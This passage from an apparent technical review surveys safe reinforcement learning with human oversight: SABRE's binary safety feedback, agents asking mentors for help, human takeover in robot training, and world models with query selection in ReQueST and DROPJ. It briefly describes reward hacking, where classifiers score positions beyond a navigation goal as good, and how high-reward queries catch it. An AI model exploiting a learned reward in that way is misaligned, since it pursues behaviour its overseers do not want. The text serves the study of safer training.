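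The rule also depends on counting visits to the same surroundings. Camera frames almost never repeat exactly, so f would stay at zero and the agent would ask at every step. Frye and Feige suggest that a neural network could judge novelty instead. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) describes a similar method in robot learning, ThriftyDAgger, which requests help based on novelty and estimated risk of failure. Like the Road Runner Blocker, such estimates can mistake a new danger for something familiar and safe.

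A subtler worry is that an agent trained on a person's choices can never do better than that person. Frye and Feige address this by showing the person progressively longer clips, so that they can see the benefit of a move they would not have chosen. In a plant-watering task, the agent clearly outperformed its teacher, but it used 1,000 questions for each of four clip lengths. The teacher in all their experiments was a program that never made a mistake.

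### A guarantee from yes-or-no answers

None of these methods can guarantee that the agent will never take an unsafe action. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) proves this guarantee for an algorithm called SABRE. The person does not have to watch live, because they answer questions between episodes about whether a particular action would be safe in a state the agent has already visited.

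SABRE starts with a set of candidate safety rules and discards those that contradict the human's answers. The agent follows only policies whose actions are safe according to every remaining rule, or else a fallback policy already known to be safe, such as standing still.

Suppose a cleaning robot is near a staircase, and each candidate rule has the form "moving forward is safe if at least k centimetres remain", with a different k. The person has said that moving forward is safe at 50 centimetres, but the remaining candidates disagree about whether it is safe at 40. The robot can roll from 50 to 40, which it knows is safe, and stop there. Reaching 40 lets it learn from the person, after the episode, whether moving forward again would have been safe.

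SABRE looks for such places deliberately. It temporarily rewards the agent for reaching states where the candidates disagree, trains a policy to collect that reward and asks about the uncertain actions in the states it visits. After enough rounds, it trains a final policy on the reward for the actual task. The theorem rests on four assumptions:

- **A reliable learner.** SABRE has a reinforcement learning algorithm that finds a nearly optimal policy for any reward with high probability, in a bounded number of episodes, while using only permitted policies.
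- **A correct set of rules.** The true safety rule is among the candidates, and the agent knows one policy that always acts safely.
- **A manageable environment.** A limited number of policies together cover everything that safe policies can reach.
- **Shrinking disagreement.** Candidates that are nearly right disagree with one another in only a small share of states.

The set of rules must also have a finite VC dimension, a measure of how flexible it is. Under these conditions, the agent takes no unsafe action during training. The final policy is also safe, and with high probability its return is within ε of the best that a safe policy can achieve. For episodes of length H, the number of episodes grows at least as fast as H⁴/ε, but the number of questions grows only as H² log(1/ε), apart from smaller factors. Halving ε therefore at least doubles the number of episodes but adds only a fixed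 number of questions.

In a simulated test with four actions and five-step episodes, SABRE learned a near-optimal policy in 7,000 episodes without taking an unsafe action. It asked about roughly 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered. The agent received numerical safety features for each action, and the candidate rules were simple linear functions of those features.

The second assumption is hard to satisfy with camera images. A single frame may not show the car's speed, so no rule based on one frame can be correct. A large neural network that takes several frames as input might express the right rule, but many versions of it would fit every answer so far and still disagree about almost any new image, which would leave the agent stuck with its fallback policy. Continuous steering is also a problem because the bound on questions grows with the number of possible actions. A car already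 sliding off the road may have no safe action left, although the assumption requires one in every state.

Bennett and colleagues call it a major limitation that their safety guarantee holds only under this assumption. Their proof also assumes that every answer is correct. A single mistaken answer of "safe" can eliminate the true rule, and the agent may then take an unsafe action that all the remaining candidates classify as safe. The labelling errors in Road Runner suggest that such mistakes are likely.

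### How rarely a safe agent can ask

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that can ask a mentor what to do in a setting where one mistake may be irreparable. They first show that unless the agent keeps asking at a steady rate, in some environments it will almost certainly fail to avoid a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly avoid. The proof divides the possible situations into more sections than the agent has questions, and the correct action in each section is unrelated to the correct action in the others, so the agent has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess adds only a little risk, but the risks accumulate. For example, a 1% risk at each of 500 steps leaves less than a 1% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

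The agent can do better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is not too complex, and if advice carries over between similar states. In symbols, the second condition is

|μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, π(s′))| ≤ L × distance between s and s′

where μ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, π is the mentor's policy and L is a constant. The algorithm mostly follows an ordinary learner, but asks whenever the current state is too far from any state where the mentor recommended the action it is about to take. Over a longer and longer run, both the share of steps with a question and the extra risk compared with the mentor fall towards zero.

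*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends this to Markov decision processes with irreversible actions, where the agent must also earn nearly as much reward as the mentor. Unlike SABRE, the agent needs no safe policy in advance, and it never observes a reward. The mentor may be imperfect, but then the agent is guaranteed only to do about as well as that mentor.

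The obstacle is the number of questions, each of which asks for the mentor's action in one state. The bound on questions in a run of T steps grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is how many numbers describe a state. Ignoring constant factors, the bound for a million steps is 100,000 questions if n is 2 and about 530,000 if n is 10. For an 84 by 84 colour image, the agent would ask at practically every step. The algorithm also needs exact distances between states and full knowledge of the current state, and Plaut and colleagues say it is not ready for practical use. They expect an initial set of recordings could reduce the questions considerably, because the agent would no longer have to cover every region by asking.

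### Human takeover in robot learning

Researchers who train real robots have mostly accepted constant human supervision and tried to shorten training. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu et al., 2024) presents HIL-SERL, a system in which robot arms learn from camera images to do jobs such as inserting a memory card or assembling a shelf. An operator takes control when the robot gets stuck or heads for trouble, and the corrections become training data. The robots reached near-perfect success rates on most tasks after one to two and a half hours of training.

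A person can watch all of a run that short, so HIL-SERL weakens the pessimistic estimates for HIRL, which assumed agents that need millions of frames. But the operator now mainly speeds up learning rather than preventing catastrophes, and much of the safety comes from a low-level controller that restricts the arm's movements. Fast tasks are still a problem. Live correction was impractical when the robot had to whip a block out of a Jenga tower, so Luo and colleagues used recorded demonstrations instead.

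Research in 2026 has sharply reduced how often the operator has to step in. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) identifies attempts that are safe but make no progress as the main demand on the operator's effort. The system detects such attempts and hands control to a learned recovery policy. The share of robot steps under human control fell from 34.3% with HIL-SERL to 14.6%, and average success rose from 81% to 88%. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) learns during training when to help and which kind of help to use. On its tasks, human control fell from 54.0% with HIL-SERL to 0.77%, again with higher success.

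The absolute figures depend heavily on the setup. For wiping a whiteboard, HIL-SERL needed human control for 30.5% of steps in the earlier experiments and 63.1% in the later ones. Both papers focus on success and intervention rates, so they show more clearly that the methods save labour than that they improve safety.

Other recent systems rely less on the operator being right. *ROVE* (2026) assumes that human interventions on humanoid robots vary in quality, and cites evidence that a poorly matched takeover can make a robot hand jump and perform worse afterwards. *OHP-RL* (2026) uses interventions to guide policy updates instead of treating them as demonstrations, and *Res-HIL* (2026) uses when operators intervene to shape the reward. None of these methods helps if the operator fails to notice a danger.

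An intervention rate of 0.77% also doesn't include the time a person spends watching. Lin and colleagues keep human takeover as an emergency override outside the learned system, so someone still has to be ready to take over during the other 99% of steps.

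## Learning a simulator from recorded images

If an agent makes its mistakes in a simulation, no one has to watch it and intervene. ReQueST and DROPJ train this simulation, called a world model, on recordings that contain no rewards.

Reddy and colleagues express the learning task as estimating the probability of a whole trajectory τ:

p(τ) ∝ p(s₀) · p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

The first factor describes how episodes begin. Each later factor is the chance of reaching the next state from the current state and action. The formula leaves out how likely the actions were, which is why it has a proportionality sign, and so one model can simulate any driver. Training adjusts the network until the recorded trajectories are as probable as possible. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

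log p(τ) = log p(s₀) + log p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) + log p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) + … + constant

Every recorded step therefore adds one term and serves as a training example. ReQueST later uses the same quantity to measure how realistic an imagined trajectory is.

### Compressing the image, then predicting

For Car Racing, both methods use a design that David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 2018. It consists of three networks.

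The first is a *variational autoencoder*. Its encoder compresses an image into a latent state z of 32 numbers, and its decoder turns those numbers back into an image. In ReQueST, the original image has 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 numbers, so the encoder must discard almost everything except the regularities of the scene. The training loss has two parts:

loss = difference between original and reconstructed image + KL(q(z | s) ‖ N(0, I))

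Here q(z | s) is the encoder's distribution over latent states for image s. The KL term penalises this distribution's distance from a standard normal distribution. This keeps the latent states close together, so points between them also decode into plausible images.

The second network is recurrent, which means that it carries a memory from step to step. Its memory h has 256 numbers and changes with each latent state and action:

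h′ = RNN(h, z, a)

The memory can hold information that a single frame lacks, such as the car's speed. The reward model later receives h and z together, 288 numbers in total.

The third is a *mixture density network*, which turns the memory into a probability distribution over the next latent state. The distribution is a weighted sum of five bell curves:

p(z′ | h′) = w₁ N(z′; μ₁, σ₁) + … + w₅ N(z′; μ₅, σ₅)

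Several curves are useful because the track is random. A bend just outside the image may turn left or right, and a single best guess would fall somewhere between the two. A mixture can give each possibility its own curve.

To run the simulator, the program encodes one real image, picks an action, updates the memory and draws the next latent state from the mixture. It then feeds that state back in and repeats. Kazantzidis and colleagues decode every latent state into an image, so a person can drive inside the simulator with the keyboard.

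Kazantzidis and colleagues trained the autoencoder first, on images alone, and then trained the other two networks on the compressed recordings. The autoencoder therefore had no information about which details matter for driving, and a small obstacle added little to its error because it covered few pixels. For Obstacle Car Racing, they used larger images, 64 latent numbers, a memory of 1,024 numbers and seven bell curves. Training this model took 42 hours on a university computing cluster.

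### Predicting many steps ahead in 3D

The apple arena is harder to simulate because the camera moves with the agent, and most of the scene is out of view at any moment. Rahtz and colleagues built a model with about 50 million adjustable weights, again in three parts:

- **Encoder.** A convolutional network processes each frame, and an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, combines the results for all frames so far into one latent state.
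- **Next-state network.** A second LSTM updates the latent state from the agent's action, without any new image.
- **Decoder.** A third network turns a latent state into a 96 × 72 image. It accounts for 28 million of the weights.

Here the three parts train together to minimize the squared difference between predicted and actual pixels. The most important choice is which predictions to compare with the real images. A model trained to predict only the next step always starts from a real image during training, but in use it starts from its own last prediction, so its errors build up. An error that grew by 5% per step would be about 11 times as large after 50 steps and 130 times as large after 100.

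Rahtz and colleagues therefore train on long predictions. For each recording, the program picks six random moments. From each, it predicts the next 150 latent states using only the recorded actions, decodes ten of them at random and compares these with the real frames:

loss = sum of ‖predicted frame(t + k) − real frame(t + k)‖²

where t is a starting moment and k is one of the ten sampled steps. Decoding only ten saves memory on the graphics processors. The 150 steps comfortably cover the 100 that the agent later plans ahead, but an episode can last 900.

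When several futures are possible, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is their average, and an average of different images is blurry. The 3D model has no mixture network to keep the possibilities separate. Its predictions are blurry, and apples appear and disappear as the agent moves. Rahtz and colleagues suspect that the architecture is responsible, but they did not isolate the cause.

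The model also has to fill in whatever the camera has not yet shown. In the arena with blocks, it placed blocks in arbitrary positions when none appeared in the first frame. Restricting where the agent starts avoided this by making the first frame more likely to show the blocks. A real machine may not be able to start with such a convenient view.

### What the recordings and training cost

Twenty contractors each spent eight hours on the 3D recordings, or 160 person-hours in total. They produced 15,000 trajectories with about 10 million frames. At 60 frames per second, that is roughly 46 hours of play, less than a third of the working time. Rahtz and colleagues trained a separate model for each of their six arenas, and each model took about two weeks to train on eight graphics processors. The error on held-out recordings was about twice the error on the training recordings, which suggests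 that more data would have helped.

To measure how the error depends on the amount of data, Rahtz and colleagues generated 100,000 further trajectories with random actions and trained models on fractions of this set, for about 17 days each. The error fell smoothly, roughly as a power law, in which multiplying the data by a fixed factor reduces the error by a fixed proportion. There was no minimum size below which the method suddenly stopped working. But each further improvement takes several times more data than the last, and they thought the gains were levelling off near 100,000 trajectories. Even their largest model still produced some blurred and incoherent images. Because the trajectories came from random actions, the result gives only a rough idea of how many hours of careful human exploration a better model would need.

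Car Racing took much less effort. Kazantzidis and colleagues stopped recording after 600 episodes because the prediction errors were barely improving and the predicted sequences looked good. Episodes in their simulator took about 30 seconds each. At that pace, one person would need about five hours to record 600 episodes.

They then repeated the rest of the procedure with world models trained on only 25 and 10 episodes. With 25 episodes, the car scored lower and spent more time on the grass, but it still drove surprisingly well even though the model predicted turns poorly. With 10, performance collapsed. A simulator can therefore be useful even when it gets part of the task visibly wrong. It is uncertain how far this applies to other tasks, because Car Racing has one road, one viewpoint and a clear colour difference between safe and unsafe ground. For safety, the drop in performance at 25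 episodes matters more than the car's ability to keep driving.

### Where the recordings come from

A world model makes later learning safer only if someone can make the recordings safely. Reddy and colleagues used random actions to make their recordings, but they suggest using safe expert demonstrations and examples of past failures instead. They also suggest adding new recordings while the agent learns, because a good model of a complex visual environment is difficult to learn from old data alone. This would improve the model for the situations the agent encounters, but it would put a partly trained agent back in the real environment.

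Human explorers are safer than random actions, but they have to explore thoroughly while avoiding danger. Rahtz and colleagues told their contractors to visit every part of the arena and look at it from many angles and distances, sometimes eating the apples and sometimes leaving them, but never to fall off the edge or touch a red block. Exploring thoroughly meant going near the edge, and some contractors fell. Rahtz and colleagues admit that they did not try very hard to prevent this and suggest paying people to be more careful.

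Some contractors also got bored and stood still or walked in straight lines for whole trajectories. The researchers detected this by counting how often each person changed direction or did nothing. The keyboard allowed only full movements, while the agent can move by any amount, so the software randomly varied the strength of each key press. To check that the recordings covered the important events, the researchers looked at how often the arena's true reward appeared. A real task would not supply that reward, so they propose training classifiers to recognise such events instead.

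They then tested whether the training recordings need to include unsafe states. They removed every recording that contained one, trained a new world model on the rest, collected new human judgements of its imagined clips and trained new reward models. Safety in deployment did not change significantly in either kind of arena.

The likely reason is that careful recordings still show positions near an edge or block, and people score those positions low. The agent can learn to stay away from an edge without a model of the fall. This explanation holds only for dangers that are visible as the agent approaches them, and some are not. Removing the bad recordings also did not make the data collection safe, because the contractors had already fallen. The experiment suggests that more careful explorers could have produced an equally safe agent.

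Kazantzidis and colleagues seem to disagree, since they want past or staged failures among the recordings. Part of the difference is terminology. Their definition of unsafe is broader, and the filtered recordings from the arena would still contain unsafe examples under it. The tasks also differ. A fall ends the episode, but a car on the grass keeps driving, so a model needs recordings of grass to predict whether the car will get back to the road. Their ablation changed the number of recordings but not the share that were unsafe, so it does not show how many failures DROPJ needs.

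### Testing an agent before deployment

Rahtz and colleagues explain that a world model must stay coherent for a whole episode and closely match the real environment before it can be used to test a finished agent. Their own models met neither requirement. Over long predictions, the scene sometimes turned into a jumble of colours, and an accident rate measured in such a scene would mean little.

Instead, they tested the components. They compared predictions with held-out recordings and used the keyboard to walk around the simulated arena, trying cases that the recordings might lack, such as stepping backwards off the edge. They also displayed the reward model's predictions as they moved. This showed the reward model's faults most clearly but was too slow for comparing many versions. They eventually chose the reward model's settings by how well the resulting agent performed in the real arena.

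They acknowledge that this tuning would not be possible in a real-world task. It also weakens the safety claim, because the method is meant to avoid trying out unproven agents for real. Their count of training violations leaves out any falls during the tuning.

### Video world models in 2025 and 2026

Much larger video models have since reduced the need for task-specific recordings. Meta's *V-JEPA 2* (2025) starts with a network trained on internet video (over a million hours, according to the survey *World Models*, 2026). Meta then trained a predictor on 62 hours of unlabelled robot recordings, not much more than the footage from the apple arena. It used the model to plan how a real robot arm would grasp and move objects in a new environment, with a single camera and a series of intermediate goals. Because the model predicts latent states rather than pixels, ReQueST or DROPJ would need to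 add a decoder before a person could judge its predictions.

The robot version of NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026) is a world model that also serves as the policy, generating actions together with video frames. After training on DROID, a dataset of 350 hours of robot interaction, it ranked first on three robot leaderboards when NVIDIA submitted it. This is strong evidence that video prediction helps with control. But the policy learns by predicting recorded actions, so it has no separate measure of what a person considers unsafe.

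Researchers also use video models to test policies in simulation, as Rahtz and colleagues envisioned. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), the policy chooses an action based on a predicted image, the world model predicts the next image from that action, and the cycle repeats without a physical robot.

The most direct application to safety is Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers adapted the video generator Veo 2 to predict the views from a two-armed robot's four cameras, then compared its predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight policy versions. The simulator ranked the policies accurately but underestimated their success rates. It also predicted that unfamiliar objects to handle would reduce performance most, followed by a new background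 and then distracting toys.

They then used an image editor to add hazards to the scene. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it shut a laptop on a pair of scissors when told to close it. Both behaviours appeared again when the team staged the scenes with real props. This improves on the arena model because engineers found the dangers without exposing anyone to them. However, each test lasted only eight seconds, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere while the gripper was touching something else.

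Later papers report even closer agreement between simulators and real robots. *RoboWorld* (Jeon and Ye, 2026) found a correlation of 0.989 between simulated and real scores, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 for the success rates of six policies, but its model received each policy's action sequence in advance, so the policy never had to react to a wrong image. A high correlation is enough for choosing the better of two policies, but approving a policy for use requires its actual failure rate, which a simulator can get wrong for every policy while still ranking them correctly.

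The simulator's errors often make policies look better than they are. *ProWorld* (2026) describes a typical error, in which the robot misses an object but the next frames show it lifting the object anyway. Its developers added failed attempts from a conventional simulator to the training data. In *DreamTrue* (2026), additional training against such errors reduced the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) reports that a repair raised the share of failures detected late in an episode from 53% to 70%, but this was measured on recordings that were also in the training data. These results support Kazantzidis and colleagues' request for recorded failures, at least where the simulator has to show what happens after a mistake.

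Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldFailBench*, tested seven world models for robots on this point, not including the Veo simulator. They ran the same policies in each model and in a conventional simulator, which served as the reference, and correlated the policies' success rates in the two for each task. The best model's correlation averaged 0.597, compared with 0.942 for a second run of the reference simulator. For the stage of a task at which each policy failed, no model's correlation exceeded 0.1, compared with 0.903 for the second reference run.

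They also looked for small changes in a scene, such as moving or turning an object, that sharply reduced a policy's success. In 95.2% of 420 comparisons, the world models underestimated how much the policy's success changed. One policy always succeeded with a bottle at one angle but never after the bottle was turned another 20 degrees. Four of the models predicted that the turn would improve the policy's success rate, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a drop of 20 percentage points.

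## Choosing which imagined behaviour to show the human

A world model can generate far more behaviour than anyone has time to judge, and most of it is uninformative. After a few examples, another clip of a car driving straight down an empty road barely improves the reward model. ReQueST uses an optimiser to search for informative clips, while DROPJ has a person produce them by driving inside the world model.

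### The value of an answer

Ideally, the agent would ask the question whose answer most improves its later behaviour. This improvement is called the value of information. Reddy and colleagues define it as the gain in performance, in the environment where the agent will be deployed, from updating the reward model with the answer. To calculate it for one imagined trajectory, a program would have to:

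1. list every set of answers the person might give, with its probability
2. retrain the reward model on each set
3. find the best policy for each retrained model
4. average the performance of each policy over all the trajectories it might produce in deployment.

It would then have to repeat this for every other candidate trajectory. With three possible labels per step, a single 50-step clip has 3⁵⁰ possible sets of answers, or about 7 × 10²³. More computing power would not fully solve the problem, because ReQueST assumes no knowledge of the deployment environment.

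Reddy and colleagues use the trolley problem to show which questions are valuable. A train is heading down one track, and the driver can divert it to another. In the training examples, either one of the tracks is empty or the current track has fewer people on it. A reward function that counts lives and one that forbids diverting harm onto anyone agree in all these cases, so labelling more of them cannot show which one the person holds. The two disagree only when both tracks have people and the current track has more. That case may be rare, but one label for it is enough to tell the two reward functions apart.

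ReQueST replaces the value of information with an acquisition function J, a score that is cheap to compute and tends to be high where an answer would help. It searches for the trajectory τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

Here log p(τ) is the trajectory's log-likelihood under the world model, used to measure realism. The constant λ ≥ 0 sets the weight on realism. The program searches using gradients. It calculates how a small change to each number in the trajectory would affect the total, adjusts the numbers accordingly and repeats. For images, it adjusts latent states instead of pixels, which takes less computation and keeps the results more realistic.

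### Four acquisition functions

In each round, ReQueST creates one trajectory for each of four acquisition functions. The person labels every step as good, unsafe or neutral, and the program retrains the reward model. This model is an ensemble of four classifiers that learn from the same labels but start from different random weights. Each classifier i outputs a probability for each label, pᵢ, and p̄ is the average across the ensemble. The predicted reward of a step weights the fixed value of each label by its average probability:

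R̂ = p̄(good) × R_good + p̄(unsafe) × R_unsafe + p̄(neutral) × R_neutral

The last column of the table describes the Car Racing videos that Reddy, Dragan and colleagues published on the project's website.

| Acquisition function | Formula | Error it should expose | Resulting clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | Average of KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄) over steps and classifiers | Steps the ensemble has not learned to label | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
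| Highest predicted reward | Sum of R̂ over steps | Bad behaviour that the model scores as good | The car follows the road and takes a turn |
| Lowest predicted reward | Minus the sum of R̂ over steps | A wrong or incomplete picture of what is unsafe | The car leaves the road as fast as it can |
| Novelty | Average distance d(τ, τ′) from each labelled trajectory τ′ | Behaviour unlike anything labelled so far | The car stands still |

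The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄) = sum over labels c of pᵢ(c) × ln(pᵢ(c) / p̄(c))

Suppose an ensemble has only two classifiers. For a certain step, one gives the labels good, unsafe and neutral probabilities of (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), and the other gives (0.05, 0.9, 0.05). The average is (0.475, 0.475, 0.05). The divergence of the first classifier from this average is

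0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.475) + 0.05 × ln(0.05 / 0.475) + 0.05 × ln(0.05 / 0.05) ≈ 0.46

By symmetry, the other classifier has the same divergence, so the disagreement score for the step is 0.46 nats (the unit of information when logarithms are natural). The highest possible score for two classifiers is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

Now suppose both classifiers output (0.475, 0.475, 0.05). The average is the same as before, but neither classifier differs from it, so the score is zero. After enough training, the classifiers should agree in this way on a truly ambiguous step, such as one where the car's wheels are exactly on the edge of the road. Further answers about such a step would not help much. A score based only on the average would be the same for this step and the disputed one.

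Disputed steps matter for safety because averaging the classifiers' predictions can obscure that one of them labels a step unsafe. With Car Racing's values of 10, −1 and 0 for good, unsafe and neutral steps, the predicted reward of the disputed step is about 4.3. An agent that plans with this average would favour the step even though one of its two classifiers confidently labels it unsafe.

Disagreement has a blind spot, however. Classifiers trained on the same labels can all make the same confident mistake about something unfamiliar, and the score is then zero. Reddy and colleagues added the novelty score partly because uncertainty is hard to estimate in neural networks, especially early in training. Its distance function compares every step of the new trajectory with every step of a labelled one:

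d(τ, τ′) = average over pairs of steps of −exp(−‖z − z′‖)

where z and z′ are the latent states of the two steps. A pair of identical states contributes −1, and a pair of very different states contributes almost 0. Novelty in this sense can be uninformative. The car stands still in the novelty clip because the labelled data mostly show it moving.

Searching for the highest predicted reward can catch reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high predicted reward through behaviour the person does not want. In the navigation task, the initial demonstrations showed neutral positions in the lower left and good positions farther up and to the right, inside the goal. The classifiers extrapolated that positions even farther up and to the right were also good, so the first queries for high reward appeared in the upper right corner, beyond the goal. The simulated user labelled them neutral, which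 corrected the error before any agent acted on it. Later queries for high reward clustered in the goal, queries for low reward clustered in the trap, and queries for disagreement fell along the borders of both.

The hardest dangers to find are those that every classifier confidently labels neutral, such as a pothole mistaken for ordinary road. The classifiers agree about the pothole, and its predicted reward is neither the highest nor the lowest available, so of the four acquisition functions, only novelty is likely to show it to the human.

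### Realism and reach

An optimiser can build a trajectory in two ways. In *collocation*, it adjusts every state and action directly, and λ determines how heavily it penalises implausible transitions. When λ is 0, the car may jump across the map between two frames. In *shooting*, the optimiser adjusts only the starting state and the actions, and the world model calculates the later states, so every transition is one that the model predicts. Reddy and colleagues write this case as λ = ∞.

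Reddy and colleagues compared settings of λ in three domains, and the best setting was different in each. In navigation, they tested only the extremes, λ = 0 and λ = ∞, and only λ = 0 worked. A query was a single transition from the agent's starting corner to any position in the square. The agent can move at most 0.01 per step, so it needs at least 142 steps to reach the opposite corner, but an unconstrained query can get there in one. They designed the task as a check in which λ = 0 should succeed and λ = ∞ should fail. The result confirms that unconstrained queries can find a distant trap, but it doesn't rule out that a longer feasible query could have reached the trap too.

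The second domain was handwritten digit classification. The training environment contained only the digits 5 to 9, and the test used 0 to 4. An intermediate λ worked best, because it let queries move away from the familiar digits while still producing readable images. However, the image generator had been trained on all ten digits, so the test digits were new only to the classifier. In a real environment, the world model's training data may not include the danger in question.

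In Car Racing, λ = ∞ worked best. Reddy and colleagues explain that strange queries add little because training and deployment are similar in this game, and that people may find such queries hard to interpret. However, the experiments used a simulated user instead of people, which Kazantzidis and colleagues describe as a reward model trained on many expert and random drives. This model may also mislabel strange images, so the comparison shows little about how well a person would interpret them.

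On images, unconstrained optimisation produced incomprehensible clips even with a high λ, so Reddy and colleagues started each query from a real recorded state instead of an optimised one. For finite λ, they also stopped the optimiser from adjusting later states directly. It could change only the weights of the world model's five predicted outcomes, for example to make an unseen bend turn left instead of right. With λ = ∞, the setting they finally used, it could choose only the actions.

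These restrictions limit which dangers a query can reveal. A Car Racing query lasts 50 steps, so it shows only what the car can reach within 50 steps of a recorded state, and only if the world model can predict it. Such queries easily reveal grass, which is always close by, but they may not reveal a danger that no recording came near. In ReQueST's most striking safety result, the agent learned about a trap it had never visited, but this depended on unconstrained queries in a task without images. The Car Racing experiment used the same starting conditions for training and testing, so it did not test whether feasible queries can reveal dangers far from any recorded state.

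Imagined queries also lose their advantage when deployment resembles training. When Reddy and colleagues tested the digit and navigation models in the training environment, ReQueST did about as well as, or worse than, methods that used human feedback on real behaviour. In that case, real behaviour already covers the relevant states, although collecting it may be unsafe.

### Which queries helped

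To see whether the acquisition functions were worth the trouble, Reddy and colleagues compared them with random samples from the same world model. Optimised queries led to much better driving in Car Racing and faster learning in the other two domains. Reddy and colleagues then removed one acquisition function at a time:

| Domain | Removals that hurt | Other findings |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Disagreement; novelty while labels were few | Removing novelty helped later, because its queries became repetitive |
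| Navigation | Disagreement | Removing any one of the others did no harm |
| Car Racing | Lowest predicted reward hurt most | Unsafe steps are rare unless the program looks for them |

Each result is an average over only three random seeds, so small differences mean little. A plausible explanation for the Car Racing result is that a classifier trained on few unsafe examples has trouble recognising unsafe steps, and searching for low predicted reward supplies more of those examples. The search depends on the classifier already being able to roughly identify what is unsafe. Given a few examples of grass, it can find many more, but it is unlikely to find a type of danger that the classifier does not yet associate with low reward.

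Rahtz and colleagues kept only the searches for high and low predicted reward in their 3D arena. They trained a first reward model on people's judgements of 500 clips of random actions, then optimised 200 more clips, half for high predicted reward and half for low. The optimiser traced the effect of each action through the world model and the reward model, then adjusted the actions, as shooting methods do.

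Random clips can easily miss important behaviour. Only about 10 of the 500 showed the agent eating an apple, so the reward model had very little to learn from when people labelled only the moment of eating. Rahtz and colleagues suspect that such labels also make optimisation harder. A clip's predicted reward barely changes until the agent reaches an apple, so small changes to its actions give the optimiser no useful signal. Their main reward model avoided this problem because people also gave partial credit for getting closer to an apple.

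The contribution of the optimised clips is uncertain. The agent's performance stopped improving after about 250 judged clips, but this figure comes from training on fractions of the whole collection, which mixed random and optimised clips.

Another objection to choosing queries by disagreement or novelty is that these criteria favour uncertain or unfamiliar states even if no sensible policy would visit them. Lindner (2023), in *Algorithmic Foundations for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argues that queries should help find a good policy, not reduce the reward model's error everywhere. His method, Information Directed Reward Learning, selects queries for this purpose and significantly outperformed earlier methods in simulated driving and continuous control.

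This is closer to the true value of information, and it should reduce the number of answers needed from the human. It could also leave gaps in what the agent knows about danger. If no good policy enters an area, questions about that area seem worthless, but an agent with a faulty world model may still end up there with little idea which states to avoid.

### Driving inside the world model

Instead of using an acquisition function, DROPJ has a person drive the car inside the world model. The person goes wherever they think the examples will be useful and leaves the road on purpose. Ten episodes, about five minutes of driving, were enough for basic Car Racing. Obstacle Car Racing took 60 episodes, about half an hour. The program then draws short segments from these drives at random for the person to judge. Kazantzidis and colleagues call this the "one-shot" technique because the person drives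 once, before any reward model exists.

The drives only supply clips for training the reward model, and the agent does not imitate them, so a clip of bad driving can be as useful as a clip of good driving.

To test the technique separately from DROPJ's other changes, Kazantzidis and colleagues created a variant called DROS. It uses the same labels and type of reward model as ReQueST, but takes its clips from a person's driving. A real person supplied the labels for both methods. DROS earned a higher average return than ReQueST at every number of labels they tried.

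The statistical support for this advantage is weak. The extended paper compares the best model from each method over ten trials and gives a p-value of 0.06 for the difference in return, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. For the share of steps on grass, the p-value is 1.0, so there is no evidence that human driving made the agent safer. In the earlier conference paper, Kazantzidis and colleagues had described ReQueST's return as significantly different from that of every other method.

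They attribute the higher return to more varied clips, which they measured with a diversity score. The calculation slides a window along a clip, scales each state vector in the window to length 1, and computes the determinant of the table of their inner products. For two states separated by an angle θ, this determinant is

1 − cos²θ

A window's value is 0 if its states point in the same direction and 1 if they are perpendicular. A clip's score is the sum of these values over all its windows. DROS clips averaged 25.64 and ReQueST clips 14.38.

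This score measures how much changes within a clip, not how much the clips differ from one another, so a hundred copies of one eventful drive would score well. A clip of a stationary car, like those ReQueST's novelty search produced in the original experiments, would score close to zero even if no one had labelled such a clip before. In a second, more relevant comparison, Kazantzidis and colleagues projected the states from both sets of clips onto a two-dimensional map. The DROS states spread across the whole map, while the ReQueST states formed tighter clusters.

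The map also had a few regions that only ReQueST covered. Kazantzidis and colleagues did not report what those regions contained, but they think these are probably rare situations that the agent does not need to prioritise. That may be true for the score in a racing game, but it is a poor assumption for safety, because a rare situation can cause an accident.

### Machine time and human foresight

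The clearest advantage of human driving is speed. On the researchers' hardware, ReQueST took 3 minutes and 14 seconds to compute one 50-step clip. Its best model used 75 clips, so the person would have waited about four hours, on top of the time spent labelling. Kazantzidis and colleagues expect longer waits in complex environments, where optimisation may need more steps. They also mention MoP-RL, a related method in which the human compares clips generated by reinforcement learning in the simulator, which adds further computation.

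However, a person need not be present for all four hours of computing. The four searches in each round are independent, so they could run on separate machines. Rahtz and colleagues needed only one round of optimisation between two rounds of human judgement, and the person doesn't have to stay at the screen while it runs. The comparison shows that ReQueST is too slow for a continuous session on one machine, but better scheduling could remove much of the wait.

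Human driving has its own drawbacks. A car with three controls is easy to drive from a keyboard, but a robot arm needs a more elaborate interface, and Kazantzidis and colleagues acknowledge that a task like flying a helicopter needs a skilled operator. Random sampling also produces many unusable queries. Two people independently reviewed the same 600 pairs of clips, and both skipped 172 of them (29%), for reasons including ambiguous behaviour and visual errors by the world model. An acquisition function could filter out some of these pairs before anyone saw them.

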